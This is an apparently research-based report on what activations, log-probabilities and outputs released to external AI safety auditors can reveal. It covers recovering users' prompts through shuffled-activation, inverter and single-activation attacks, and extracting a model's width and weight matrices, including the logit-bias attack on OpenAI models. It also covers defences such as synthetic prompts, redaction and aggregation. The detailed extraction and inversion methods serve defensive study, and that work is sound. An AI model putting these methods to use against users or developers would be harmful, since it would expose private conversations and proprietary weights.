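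Time is less of a problem for an attacker who has the weights. Thomas and colleagues typically recovered 50 tokens in about two minutes on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. If the time per token stayed the same, a 1,000-token conversation would take 40 minutes, and all 10,000 conversations would take about nine months on one machine. Recovery from a model with 70 billion parameters would take several times longer, but an attacker could use many machines or pick out the conversations worth reading.

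Both searches start from the first token, so neither could begin if the auditor received activations only for the model's response. Even the first response activation depends on the user's entire message. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the final activation alone is enough in principle to identify the prompt, but they leave designing an efficient method to future work.

### Shuffled activations

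Thomas and colleagues tested their search on 1,000 prompts at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered every Gemma prompt exactly, and at least 99.7% of the Llama prompts at each layer. These prompts were at most 50 tokens long, but smaller tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results. Most errors occurred when line breaks, hyphens or accidental repetitions, such as "the price price was high", led the search to accept a wrong token too early.

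The attack was designed to test three schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, that let one company run a model on another party's text without reading it. Running a model with every step encrypted is thousands of times slower than running it normally. To save time, these schemes reveal activations at some steps but shuffle the numbers first. A developer might be tempted to shuffle activations in the same way before sending them to an auditor.

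Thomas and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover a prompt from shuffled activations without exponential computing power, by finding the input one token at a time. Shuffling was supposed to protect prompts because there are too many possible orders to try. *PermLLM* (2024) puts the number for one type of shuffled data at more than 2¹¹⁷. It acknowledges that an attacker could instead try every possible input and look for one that produces the same set of numbers, but assumes that this would take exponential computing power.

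If the scheme shuffles the 4,096 numbers within each activation, the attacker can sort them from smallest to largest, do the same for each candidate's activation, and compare the sorted lists. This works because shuffling doesn't change the values, and the sorted list is almost as distinctive as the original vector.

If the scheme shuffles the order of the tokens instead, the attacker compares the activation of each single-token prompt with all the shuffled activations. Only the first token's activation can match, since the others also depend on earlier text. The attacker then looks for the second token among the remaining activations, and so on. When Thomas and colleagues applied both kinds of shuffling together, their attack still exactly recovered at least 97.6% of prompts at every layer tested.

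In STIP and Centaur, the company running the model has shuffled weights and lacks the table that turns tokens into vectors. This doesn't protect the user much. Many models use the same table to turn the last activation into predicted tokens, so the company already has a shuffled copy. If a model uses separate tables, the company can collect the vectors from repeated requests. PermLLM reveals the shuffled numbers only to the user, who already knows the prompt. The attack would matter if anyone else received them.

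Thomas and colleagues did not break a shuffle that mixes numbers freely between tokens, and their search largely failed against shuffling combined with added noise. *Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of their paper, proposes Cascade, a scheme that splits the sequence of tokens between several parties, so a developer could not use it just by rearranging the file sent to one auditor. The failure of the three schemes is a good reason to distrust any method that relies mainly on the number of possible arrangements.

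### Long prompts and a larger model

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) includes a malicious safety auditor among its attackers. The auditor has permission to examine activations and follows the agreed procedure, but secretly keeps a copy to invert later. The experiments include much longer prompts and a model with 70 billion parameters.

When the auditor has the weights, the attack works on the whole prompt at once. It starts with a blank input vector for each token, adjusts all the vectors until the model's activations resemble the stolen ones, then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. This becomes unstable in deeper layers, where gradients can become enormous. Dong and colleagues therefore built each input vector from a fixed set of 4,096 basis vectors and adjusted only the amount of each. This keeps the gradients under control and makes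 the search much smaller than choosing among 128,000 tokens.

The main measure of success was F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many tokens the original and the reconstruction share. Using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the attack recovered a medical question of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 86.9. With the best settings, the average F1 was 97.9 on the longest prompts in a set of mental-health questions. The attack recovered none of the long prompts perfectly, but the errors hid little of their content. In one message about a family dispute, it recovered the mentions of the writer's pregnancy and her arguments with her former partner, though it made mistakes such as replacing "friend" with "boyfriend".

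Using a larger model did not protect prompts from recovery. With the same settings, the attack's F1 score on mental-health questions was 78.5 for Llama-3-8B and 88.3 for Llama-3.3-70B, although the figure for the larger model is uncertain by about five points. Attacking the larger model took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory. Dong and colleagues suggest that its wider activations keep more information.

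Releasing only later layers protects prompts against some attacks much more than others. Dong and colleagues exactly recovered 52.6% of prompts of up to 63 tokens from layer 2 of the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, 27.4% from layer 24 and 4.0% from the last layer. But the token-by-token search works almost as well on late layers as on early ones, so the decline mostly reflects a weakness of Dong and colleagues' method. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that a single layer is enough for attacks on the key-value cache.

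### An auditor without the weights

An auditor who can't run the model privately may still be able to submit thousands of their own prompts and record the resulting activations. They can then train a second model, called an inverter, to translate activations into text. Given the activations from a user's conversation, the inverter predicts the original text. Training it requires activations from the same model and layer, but not the model's weights or real users' conversations.

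Dong and colleagues trained inverters based on T5, a small model often used for translation. They first used a large set of short instructions, and for longer prompts they used NoRobots, a public collection of 9,485 examples on general topics.

| Prompts to recover | Audited model | Training prompts | Recovered exactly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions, 26 tokens on average | Llama-3.1-8B | Short instructions | 61% | 97 |
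| NoRobots test prompts, 89 tokens on average | Llama-3.1-8B | Short instructions | 13% | 66 |
| Synthetic prompts, 177 tokens on average | Llama-3.1-8B | Short instructions | 0% | 73 |
| The 100 longest mental-health questions | Llama-3.3-70B | NoRobots | 2% | 91 |
| The 100 longest coding tasks | Llama-3.3-70B | NoRobots | 0% | 60 |

The result on mental-health questions is the most worrying for the example audit. An inverter trained on fewer than 10,000 general prompts recovered most of the words in long, private messages from the activations of a model the same size as the example's. Recovery was much less accurate for coding prompts because the training data contained too little similar text. An auditor could improve it by training on prompts closer to those of real users, and an auditor of a deployed chatbot would have a fair idea of what its users ask.

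Reconstructions made with the weights, by adjusting input vectors, tend to contain stray characters or foreign words, which are easy to spot. The trained inverter, which works without the weights, writes fluent text but may leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end. An auditor who can't run the model also can't check this text against the activations, and might believe something false about a user.

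Many companies build their models by fine-tuning an open one, so Dong and colleagues also tried using the open model's weights in place of the target model's. They could almost always tell from the activations which family a model belonged to. They then trained the open model to imitate the target's activations and ran the weights-based attack on the imitation. The best F1 was only 43 on mental-health questions, for a medical version of Llama-3-8B. A trained inverter therefore seems more dangerous for a model fine-tuned from an open one.

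In the example request, the auditor asks for activations on 2,000 of its own prompts. These are safe on their own, since the auditor already knows the text, but they could help train an inverter if the auditor later obtained activations from users' conversations. Returning only averages makes this harder. Dong and colleagues' inverter read the activations of every token, so training one to work from averages would be a different task.

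### Recovering text from a single activation

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) took up the problem that Nikolaou and colleagues left open in *Rep2Text*, but did not recover the text exactly. They trained an adapter that turns the final token's activation into several vectors. Another language model takes these vectors as input in place of words and generates the text from them. Training used 640,000 Wikipedia passages with their activations and took seven hours on two graphics processors. The model that generates the text need not come from the same family as the audited model. A Llama model did slightly better on activations from Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B than on those from its own family.

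The adapter recovered about half of the words in 16-token passages and a smaller share in longer ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap fell from about 60% for 8 tokens to 36% for 64. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, overlap was 30% for both 128 and 256 tokens, but a language model judge still scored the reconstructions at least 0.68 out of 1 for staying on topic.

The recovered prompts often contain wrong details. In one case, the adapter changed a sentence's reference to the 37th Academy Awards to the 80th. On short summaries of patients' cases, which were unlike anything in its training data, it often kept the medical subject but made up details, such as an implausible body mass index. Such output would be poor evidence about a patient, but it could still disclose what kind of illness the patient had.

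Zhao and colleagues needed far more examples than the 2,000 in the request, and their results kept improving up to 640,000. If the model is open, an attacker can produce as many as they like. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a similar inverter for a single activation of 2,048 numbers, trained on examples made by running prompts through a public copy of the model.

Someone who has the weights can also use a single activation to confirm a guess. Suppose the prompt is a clinic's standard form, and the attacker knows everything in it except the patient's name and diagnosis. The attacker can run the model on every combination of patient and diagnosis and see which one reproduces the activation. With 1,000 patients and 100 diagnoses, that takes 100,000 runs. The theorem makes a false match very unlikely, as long as the attacker has the rest of the text exactly right.

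Averaging activations over a response removes the token-by-token record but might not stop an attacker from recovering the prompt, since the attacker can average the activations of each guess in the same way. The researchers did not test their attacks on such averages, so developers shouldn't assume averaged activations are anonymous.

### Recovering prompts from outputs

Even if an auditor never receives activations, a model's output probabilities can still reveal the prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) shows how to recover hidden prompts from the probabilities that a model gives to every possible next token. A model computes all of these from its last activation with a fixed matrix, so a list of 128,000 probabilities contains no more independent numbers than the activation does. Nazir and Finlayson could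 therefore compress the list without losing information and combine the probabilities from many steps of a response. Their method recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, and in one case raised the rate from 17% to 60%.

An auditor can even recover some prompts from the response text alone. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so that it could work back from a response to its prompt. They trained it on text generated by the target model and then on 400 user prompts with their responses. From a single response by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, it recovered about 65% of 100 test prompts exactly. A similar model recovered only 17% from the responses of Llama-2-7B, which splits text into different tokens. The training prompts were only about 25 to 30 tokens long.

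Dong and colleagues compared their attack with older attacks on outputs, using the same 479 short prompts. The older methods recovered 16% of the prompts exactly from response text and 25% from probabilities, while the new attack recovered 53% from activations at layer 2. The difference was much larger for long prompts. For the 384-token message about the family dispute, the text-based method produced one unrelated sentence about managing tension.

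Activations are therefore the greatest risk for long conversations, but full probabilities also need protection. A developer should treat log-probabilities from real conversations as though they might contain the user's words. The access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues place log-probabilities one level below activations, which could make them seem safe to share, but they are harmless to users only when they come from the auditor's own prompts.

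### Learning about users without recovering their words

An auditor can learn private facts about users from activations without reconstructing their prompts. To infer users' gender, the auditor could write prompts in which the speaker is clearly a man or a woman, then use the activations from those prompts to build a probe, as with the deception probe. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, and the same method could work for occupation, religion or illness if the model represents them.

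Cyberey and colleagues found that models represent gender. Similar leaks occur in embeddings, the vectors that search software uses to summarise text. Song and Raghunathan, whom Słowikowski and Majewski cite, read sensitive attributes from embeddings.

A verbaliser, which describes an activation in words, can reveal attributes that nobody thought to test for. It might output "a nurse is worried about a mistake with a patient's medicine" without repeating anything the nurse wrote. Errors in the details make such descriptions less useful for recovering text, but they capture broad themes more reliably, and these often include a person's job or illness.

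Even the safest output in the example, one probe score per response, can leak user data this way. A single number can show whether the user is pregnant. A dishonest auditor could build a probe for pregnancy and submit it as a deception probe. The developer would see only a list of 8,192 numbers and would have to test the probe on sample conversations to find out what it detects.

Giving an auditor a score for every token would be riskier than giving one score per response. The STIP and Centaur papers argue that their shuffled activations reveal less than a single number computed from each activation, and assume that nobody could recover text from such numbers. Thomas and colleagues show mathematically that a random weighted sum of an activation's entries is often enough to distinguish two activations that are far apart. They think their search would plausibly work on such sums but have not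 tested this. A linear probe's score is also a weighted sum, although its weights are not random. An auditor with the model's weights and a score for every token might therefore be able to recover the conversation.

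## What activations reveal about the model

The activations in the example request contain no user data, but they reveal facts about the developer's model. The auditor can learn some of these from the shape of the files and, with the right combination of internal data, can also calculate some of the weights.

| What the auditor receives | What it discloses about the model |
|---|---|
| The text of many responses | Examples for training an imitation |
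| 20 log-probabilities | The number format of the logits |
| Full log-probabilities for thousands of prompts | The width, and the last weight matrix up to a change of basis |
| One activation vector | The width |
| Activations from every layer | The number of layers, and richer examples for an imitation |
| A record of which experts processed each token | The number of experts, and how many the model uses at once |
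| The numbers on both sides of a weight matrix | That matrix |
| The size of the weights file | The approximate number of weights |

### Dimensions, experts and file sizes

An auditor can learn the model's width by counting the numbers in any vector from the example request, which has 8,192. One file comes from layer 60, so the model has at least 60 layers. Activations from every layer would show that it has 80. The auditor could then estimate the number of weights with a common rule of thumb, 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. The result is 64 billion, close to the true 70 billion.

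The rule doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A record of the router's choices reveals much more about the number of experts than the width does. If the experts' labels run from 0 to 255 and eight labels appear next to each token, the layer has at least 256 experts and uses eight per token. A competitor could use this to estimate how much the model costs to run relative to its size. Auditors may still want the record. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a proposed audit system that offers analysis of expert routing as well as activations and steering.

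McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, a company that supplies enclaves for such audits. They report that even the size of the weights file or of the code that runs the model can be highly sensitive. Anyone who knows the size of the weights file can divide it by the number of bytes per weight to get the total number of weights, including those in every expert. For example, a 140 GB file with two bytes per weight holds 70 billion weights. From that number, a competitor can work out how much hardware the model needs and roughly what each answer costs to produce.

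The division requires knowing the number format, and log-probabilities are a clue to it. Software that computes log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every logit. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues searched for a constant that, when added to 20 log-probabilities, would give values that a particular format can represent. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. A developer can store weights in a different format from logits, so these findings don't prove how many bits each weight takes up.

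### Finding the width from outputs

People outside a company can learn a model's width without seeing any activations. The model computes its logits from the last activation *h* with a weight matrix *W*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every number in *h*:

logits = *W h*

In a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, each list of logits contains three numbers but is always a weighted sum of the two columns of *W*. All the lists therefore lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who collects outputs will notice that the third list and every later one are combinations of the first two, and can conclude that the width is 2. In the same way, the outputs of a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 fill only 8,192 dimensions.

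Computers round numbers, so real outputs never fit such a plane exactly. Researchers therefore put the outputs into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. The values drop sharply after the 8,192nd, because only rounding errors remain. The method also works on log-probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) subtract the average log-probability from each list, which removes the constant that the software introduced.

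Adding a little noise to the outputs doesn't hide the model's width. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) cites a standard result in matrix theory that small disturbances don't remove the drop in singular values. To hide the drop, the noise would have to be about as large as the smallest genuine singular value.

The outputs also disclose *W*, but not completely. Write *Q* for a matrix of many outputs and *H* for the activations that produced them, so that *Q* = *WH*. For any invertible matrix *G*,

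*WH* = (*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*H*)

so the outputs fit *WG* just as well as *W*. An attacker learns the matrix up to a change of basis, meaning without the coordinate system that the model uses internally. In the example model, *W* would have about 1 billion entries, or 1.5% of the weights.

A developer that returns full log-probabilities gains little by withholding the last layer's activations. Nazir and Finlayson proved that a model's log-probabilities for slightly more tokens than its width determine the last activation up to a linear transformation, provided that the chosen tokens' rows of *W* are independent. This change of basis does little to protect the activation itself, because a linear probe works equally well after it.

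### The 2024 attacks on commercial models

Two teams used this algebra on OpenAI's models at about the same time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did so with OpenAI's permission in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's programming interface (API) returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens, which lifted them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. They then subtracted the bias to find how far each token's logit was from that of the first choice, and repeated this with the next four.

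| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the matrix only from ada and babbage and deleted everything they had taken.

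Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width, which they said cost less than $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two, and that about 500 corrupted outputs had inflated the count. The appeal to powers of two is weak, because babbage-002's width is 1,536. They inferred from the guessed width that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active weights, and possibly many more in total if it was a mixture of experts.

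Both companies then restricted API requests that combined a bias with log-probabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google acted after a 90-day notice period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The restrictions made the attack roughly ten times as expensive but still possible. An attacker can raise a token's bias until that token overtakes the model's first choice, and the bias needed equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so the attack did not work on its models.

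Finlayson and colleagues thought the leak did more good than harm, because it lets outsiders check which model a company is running. Each model's outputs occupy a different subspace. In their tests on a small open model, Pythia-70m, an output fitted the subspace of the training checkpoint that produced it, but not those of the checkpoints before and after. If a model's answers change but the subspace doesn't, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. The example request requires the developer to supply the same version that produced the 10,000 conversations. An auditor could test this with full log-probabilities from both the supplied model and the one that produced the conversations. A match would be good evidence, but a developer could cause a mismatch with a little fine-tuning.

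### Calculating a weight matrix from activations

Activations make this kind of attack much easier if the auditor sees both the input and the output of a weight matrix. Suppose one step of a model of width 2 multiplies a row vector by an unknown 2×2 matrix. Two input-output pairs are enough to recover all four entries, as long as the inputs are linearly independent. If (1, 0) goes in and (3, 1) comes out, the first row of the matrix is (3, 1). If (1, 1) goes in and (5, 2) comes out, the two rows add up to (5, 2), so the second row is (2, 1).

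For a matrix *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the auditor stacks 8,192 independent inputs into a matrix *X* and the corresponding outputs into a matrix *Y*:

*Y* = *XW*, so *W* = *X*⁻¹*Y*

Each pair contains 16,384 two-byte numbers. All 8,192 pairs take up 268 MB, only twice the size of the matrix an auditor can recover from them. That matrix contains 67 million weights, about 0.1% of the example model. The auditor sees both sides of each pair in the model's own coordinates, so there is no unknown change of basis.

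An ordinary-looking data request could supply such pairs. A layer's value vectors, which are stored in the key-value cache, are the activations from the layer below, rescaled to a standard size and multiplied by a weight matrix. The auditor can do the rescaling without help, and any fixed adjustment the model makes to each entry becomes part of the recovered matrix. An auditor who received both the activations and the cache for 8,192 suitable tokens, or eight or nine of the example's conversations, could in principle solve for that layer's value matrix. The value matrices of all 80 layers together make up about 1% of the model's weights. The example request prevents this recovery by excluding the cache.

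Averaging activations over a response would not prevent an auditor from recovering a weight matrix *W* if the developer took the averages directly before and after it. If each output equals its input times *W*, the average output equals the average input times *W*. The limit of 2,000 prompts gives better protection, because 2,000 pairs of averaged inputs and outputs leave most of a matrix with 8,192 rows undetermined.

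Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out this calculation on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. They attacked partly encrypted schemes such as Centaur. The shuffling in these schemes had already failed to hide prompts, and it did not hide the weights either.

The scheme shuffles the activations into a new order every time, so the attacker first has to put them in a common order. To do this, the attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly and matches each number in one list of activations with the nearest number in another. The numbers differ slightly between runs because the encryption software introduces tiny random rounding errors, but the matching was correct for more than 98% of the entries. The original order remains unknown, but the attacker doesn't need it, because a network whose rows and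 columns are reordered consistently computes the same thing.

Li and colleagues needed about 33,000 queries to copy Pythia-70m and 49,000 to copy GPT-2, at an estimated cost of under a dollar each. They evaluated the copies by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 21.1 and the copy 47.9, but at most six minutes of fine-tuning lowered the copy's to 21.2. Accuracy fell as the models grew, and the example model is about a thousand times the size of Pythia-70m. The schemes they attacked also let the user see the inputs and outputs of every matrix, which few safety audits would require.

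### Nonlinear steps, missing sides and noise

The calculation fails if a nonlinear step lies between the two sets of numbers. Even activations from adjacent layers have such steps between them, in both the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the example request takes activations ten layers apart. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no obvious way to extend their attack past the last matrix, because one nonlinear step was enough to stop it.

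Researchers have since found ways past this obstacle, so far on small models. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete layer of about a million weights by choosing the inputs and observing only the final token's output. They first measured the attention block's combined effect, using sequences that made the block behave simply. Next they worked out the feed-forward block. They then submitted a sequence together with its negative, used the known feed-forward block to infer what attention had contributed, and separated the attention heads. Finally, they adjusted all the estimates together to fit the observed outputs.

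The attack worked in all 72 runs. On the largest block it took 268,088 queries, about one for every four weights. In a 16-bit format that large models often use, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%. But Zheng and colleagues used random weights instead of a trained model, assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, and left out the position signals that real models use. By their formulas, copying one of the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take about 31 million queries. They also cite a November 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues on several layers at once, which handles position signals but has worked only on small artificial models, with far more precise arithmetic than commercial models use. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), a theoretical study of recovering attention weights, identifies no immediate implications for real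 systems.

Zheng and colleagues' attacker must be able to feed in any vector, which ordinary users can't do because they can only submit tokens. An auditor who can steer the model may be able to. If the interface adds any vector the auditor chooses at one layer and returns the activation from the next, the auditor can set the layer's input to almost anything and see the output. Steering and reading activations are each much safer alone. The example request keeps them separate by returning no activations after steering.

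An auditor who sees only the inputs or only the outputs of a matrix multiplication cannot solve for the matrix. A developer could therefore try multiplying the activations by a secret matrix before each release, but this does not stop an auditor who obtains the same activations under two different secret matrices from converting one release into the other. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes this problem in a system where several parties run a model together and no party is meant to obtain all the weights. If the same input passes through at two different times, a participant can solve for the matrix that links the two sets of activations. The paper considers the attack impractical because inputs normally differ and are easy to control. An auditor, however, chooses the prompts and can repeat them.

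Rounding and noise make the calculation less accurate, especially when the inputs are similar. When two inputs are nearly identical, the difference between their outputs may be smaller than the rounding error, and solving the equations magnifies that error. Li and colleagues collected 16 times as many pairs as the algebra requires and discarded the least reliable directions in the data. Collecting four times as many pairs roughly halves the error from random noise in the outputs, so a developer that relies on noise also has to limit the number of pairs.

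### Training an imitation

An outsider may not need the exact weights to copy a model. Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the answers of a "teacher" model, and it requires only ordinary access to the teacher. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) is about defending against people who collect a model's answers through many accounts at once.

Activations could make distillation more efficient. Each token of text gives the student only the word the teacher produced, whereas an activation at one layer gives it 8,192 numbers to match. Those numbers also reflect other words the teacher could have produced. If the student has a different width, it can learn a conversion between its own activations and the teacher's.

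There is little evidence that this works on large models. Dong and colleagues built an imitation of a medical model to recover prompts. It did poorly at that task, which doesn't show much about whether it could replace the original. It also started from nearly the same weights as the original, which a competitor copying a closed model would not have.

The example request adds little to what someone trying to imitate the model can already get. It returns 2,000 responses with four averaged vectors each, and a paying customer could collect far more text in an afternoon. The activations of all 10,000 conversations at one layer would be much more useful to an imitator, because they cover 10 million tokens.

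### Weight theft, architecture and training methods

McCann-Sayles and Verma say that developers refuse deeper access mainly because they fear leaking weights or architecture. McCann-Sayles and Verma offer a technical remedy, so they have an interest in presenting the problem this way, but other evidence supports them. In its GPT-4 report, which Carlini and colleagues quote, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's architecture, hardware and training methods.

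Weight theft would do the most damage, since a thief could run the model and remove its safeguards. But there is little evidence that anyone could steal a large model by calculating its weights from activations. Published attacks have recovered either one matrix from commercial models or all the main matrices from models at least several hundred times smaller than the example model. Copying the weights file would be a better way to steal the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists model theft among the risks of remote audits and points to insiders, cyberattacks and nation-states. An audit adds to the risk of theft mainly by opening a new connection to the machines that hold the weights.

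Activations directly reveal one part of a model's architecture, its width, which outsiders have already obtained for commercial models for as little as a dollar. It is much less clear that revealing the width harms the developer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last weight matrix, and Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor improve its own. Expert routing and total size probably matter more, because they reveal design choices and running costs that the width does not.

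Activations reveal less about training methods than documents and conversations do. Charnock and colleagues link the risk of exposing training choices mostly to the information that developers give evaluators, such as details of the training data. However, Dong and colleagues can identify a model's family from its activations, which could embarrass a company that had quietly built its product on someone else's open model. An auditor who uses a verbaliser to look for hidden motives may also learn what the developer rewarded during training, though this leak is part of what the audit was meant to find.

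## Choosing the inputs and reducing what is released

Activations expose users only if the model has read users' text, so the best protection is to run the audit on text that doesn't come from users. When an audit needs real conversations, the developer can remove personal details first, release less of each activation, or release only totals over many conversations. Adding random noise can protect these totals with little effect on the audit, but enough noise to guarantee the privacy of a single activation makes that activation useless.

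### Prompts without customers' text

An auditor can write prompts, generate them with another model, take them from a public collection, or use conversations whose authors have agreed to share them. The resulting activations still reveal facts about the model, but the developer can release them without exposing its customers.

Generated prompts can be realistic. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) created medical conversations for a privacy test by drawing imaginary patients from a synthetic database of 47 diseases and having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write what each might send to a chatbot. A developer can help by telling the auditor which topics its users raise. Anthropic has done something similar to make Claude refuse less often. In remarks quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company says it looked at the topics of users' conversations, then hired people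 to write new examples and generated synthetic ones.

Public datasets can also contain sensitive data. WildChat has a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT models. Annamalai and colleagues note that it used to include several sensitive chats, and anyone with an old copy presumably still has them.

Consent should cover outside auditors specifically. People who take part in Anthropic's research interviews can make choices about how the company uses their answers, and Anthropic may share the answers with outside researchers in line with those choices. Someone who has only let a company train on their conversations has not agreed to have them shared with outsiders.

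### What invented prompts miss

Even prompts that match real use can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000, a set of 2,000 prompts has about a 2% chance of triggering the misbehaviour. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 300,000 prompts.

Auditors also can't write prompts for uses they haven't thought of. Anthropic argues that people use language models so widely and in such varied ways that those uses are hard to understand, even with considerable testing before release. *Clio* (2024), which describes the company's tool for analysing conversations in bulk, reports that real traffic revealed coordinated misuse that was invisible in any single conversation, and safety classifiers that flagged too much or too little. Tlaie and Farrell add that the same model can behave very differently from one application to another. An auditor who lacks a business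 customer's instructions to the model may never see how it behaves in that customer's application. A model may also recognise an invented prompt as a test, whereas Anthropic's measurements suggest that models almost never think they are being tested in real conversations.

An audit therefore needs real traffic if its claim is about how often something happens in use, as in the example, but it may need it only for the last step. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, designed their own studies of how people use Claude. The teams could practise on WildChat before Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 real conversations. Anthropic left out business and API customers, so the results don't cover them. The example request similarly leaves users' conversations until the probe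 is finished.

### Redacting conversations before the model runs

Redaction has to happen before the model reads the text. If the developer deletes only the activations at a patient's name, later activations may still contain traces of the name. If software replaces the name first, no activation can contain it, and an attacker can't use the activations to check a guess at the name.

Redaction software misses some personal details. Annamalai and colleagues had language models summarise 100 of their invented medical chats while leaving out personally identifying information. The summaries by Claude Haiku 3 still gave the person's gender in 53% of cases, their disease in 49%, a symptom in 27% and their age in 22%. Those by a small Qwen model included a symptom in 92%. None of these details identifies anyone alone, but together they can single a person out. Redacting a full conversation is probably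 harder, since a summary can skip the details.

Redaction also damages the evidence. Suppose a user writes that their 47-year-old father has a history of lung cancer and now has swollen lymph nodes, and the model replies that there is nothing to worry about. If the age and cancer history are redacted, the auditor can't tell whether the reply was a lie. Blanks in the text might also make the model treat it as a test. Plausible substitutes read more naturally, but changing "lung cancer" to "asthma" could turn a false answer into a reasonable one. The developer also has to run the model again on the altered text, so the auditor gets activations from that run instead of the original conversation.

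### Releasing less of each activation

| What leaves the developer's machines | What the audit loses | What someone could still infer |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, every token | Signals that are clearer at other layers | Nearly all the text |
| One layer, one token | Signals elsewhere in the response | The topic and some words; whether a guessed prompt is right |
| One layer, averaged over the response | Which sentence was false | The topic and the user's traits; possibly whether a guess is right |
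| A short list of sparse features | Anything not on the list | Whatever the listed features represent |
| One probe score | The means to check a flag | Any trait that the probe detects |
| A count over many conversations | Every individual case | One person's result, by comparing counts |

Choosing a later layer does little to protect user data. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained an attacker to recover clinical notes from the activations of LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The attacker recovered 84.7% of tokens from layer 4 and 81.1% from layer 16.

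Releasing activations for fewer tokens helps much more. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tried to recover 32-token prompts from GPT-2's activations. A trained inverter recovered 94% of the prompts exactly when it had the activation at every token. Given one activation per prompt, a similar inverter recovered none exactly and got only 8% of the tokens right. A single activation is safer than a sequence but still not anonymous, because the second inverter was small and Zhao and colleagues did far better with a full language model.

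Averaging over the response hides short lies. A false claim that takes up 20 tokens of a 400-token answer shifts the average only a twentieth as far as a lie that runs through the whole answer. An auditor concerned about short lies could instead ask for the probe's highest score on any sentence, which is still one number.

Releasing sparse features instead of full activations can still expose user data, even though most features are inactive at any moment. Someone who has the autoencoder and the strengths of all the active features can combine them to approximate the original activation, then try to recover the input from it. The parties should agree beforehand on a short list of features to release and check what each one responds to. An auditor could use a distress feature, for example, to learn which users were distressed.

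A probe score can be less precise than the four-byte score in the example. Sorting scores into ten bands still lets the auditor see how the number of flags changes with the cutoff, which a yes-or-no result would not.

Comparing two counts can reveal information about an individual even when neither count does so alone. If the probe flags 104 of 10,000 conversations, and 103 of the remaining 9,999 after one user deletes theirs, that user's conversation was flagged. A rule against reporting on small groups wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large.

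### Summaries of real traffic

A developer can also release written descriptions of groups of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues explain how Anthropic's tool Clio, which the company has renamed Anthropic Insights, does this:

1. A small language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations.
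3. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. Another model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5. A grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

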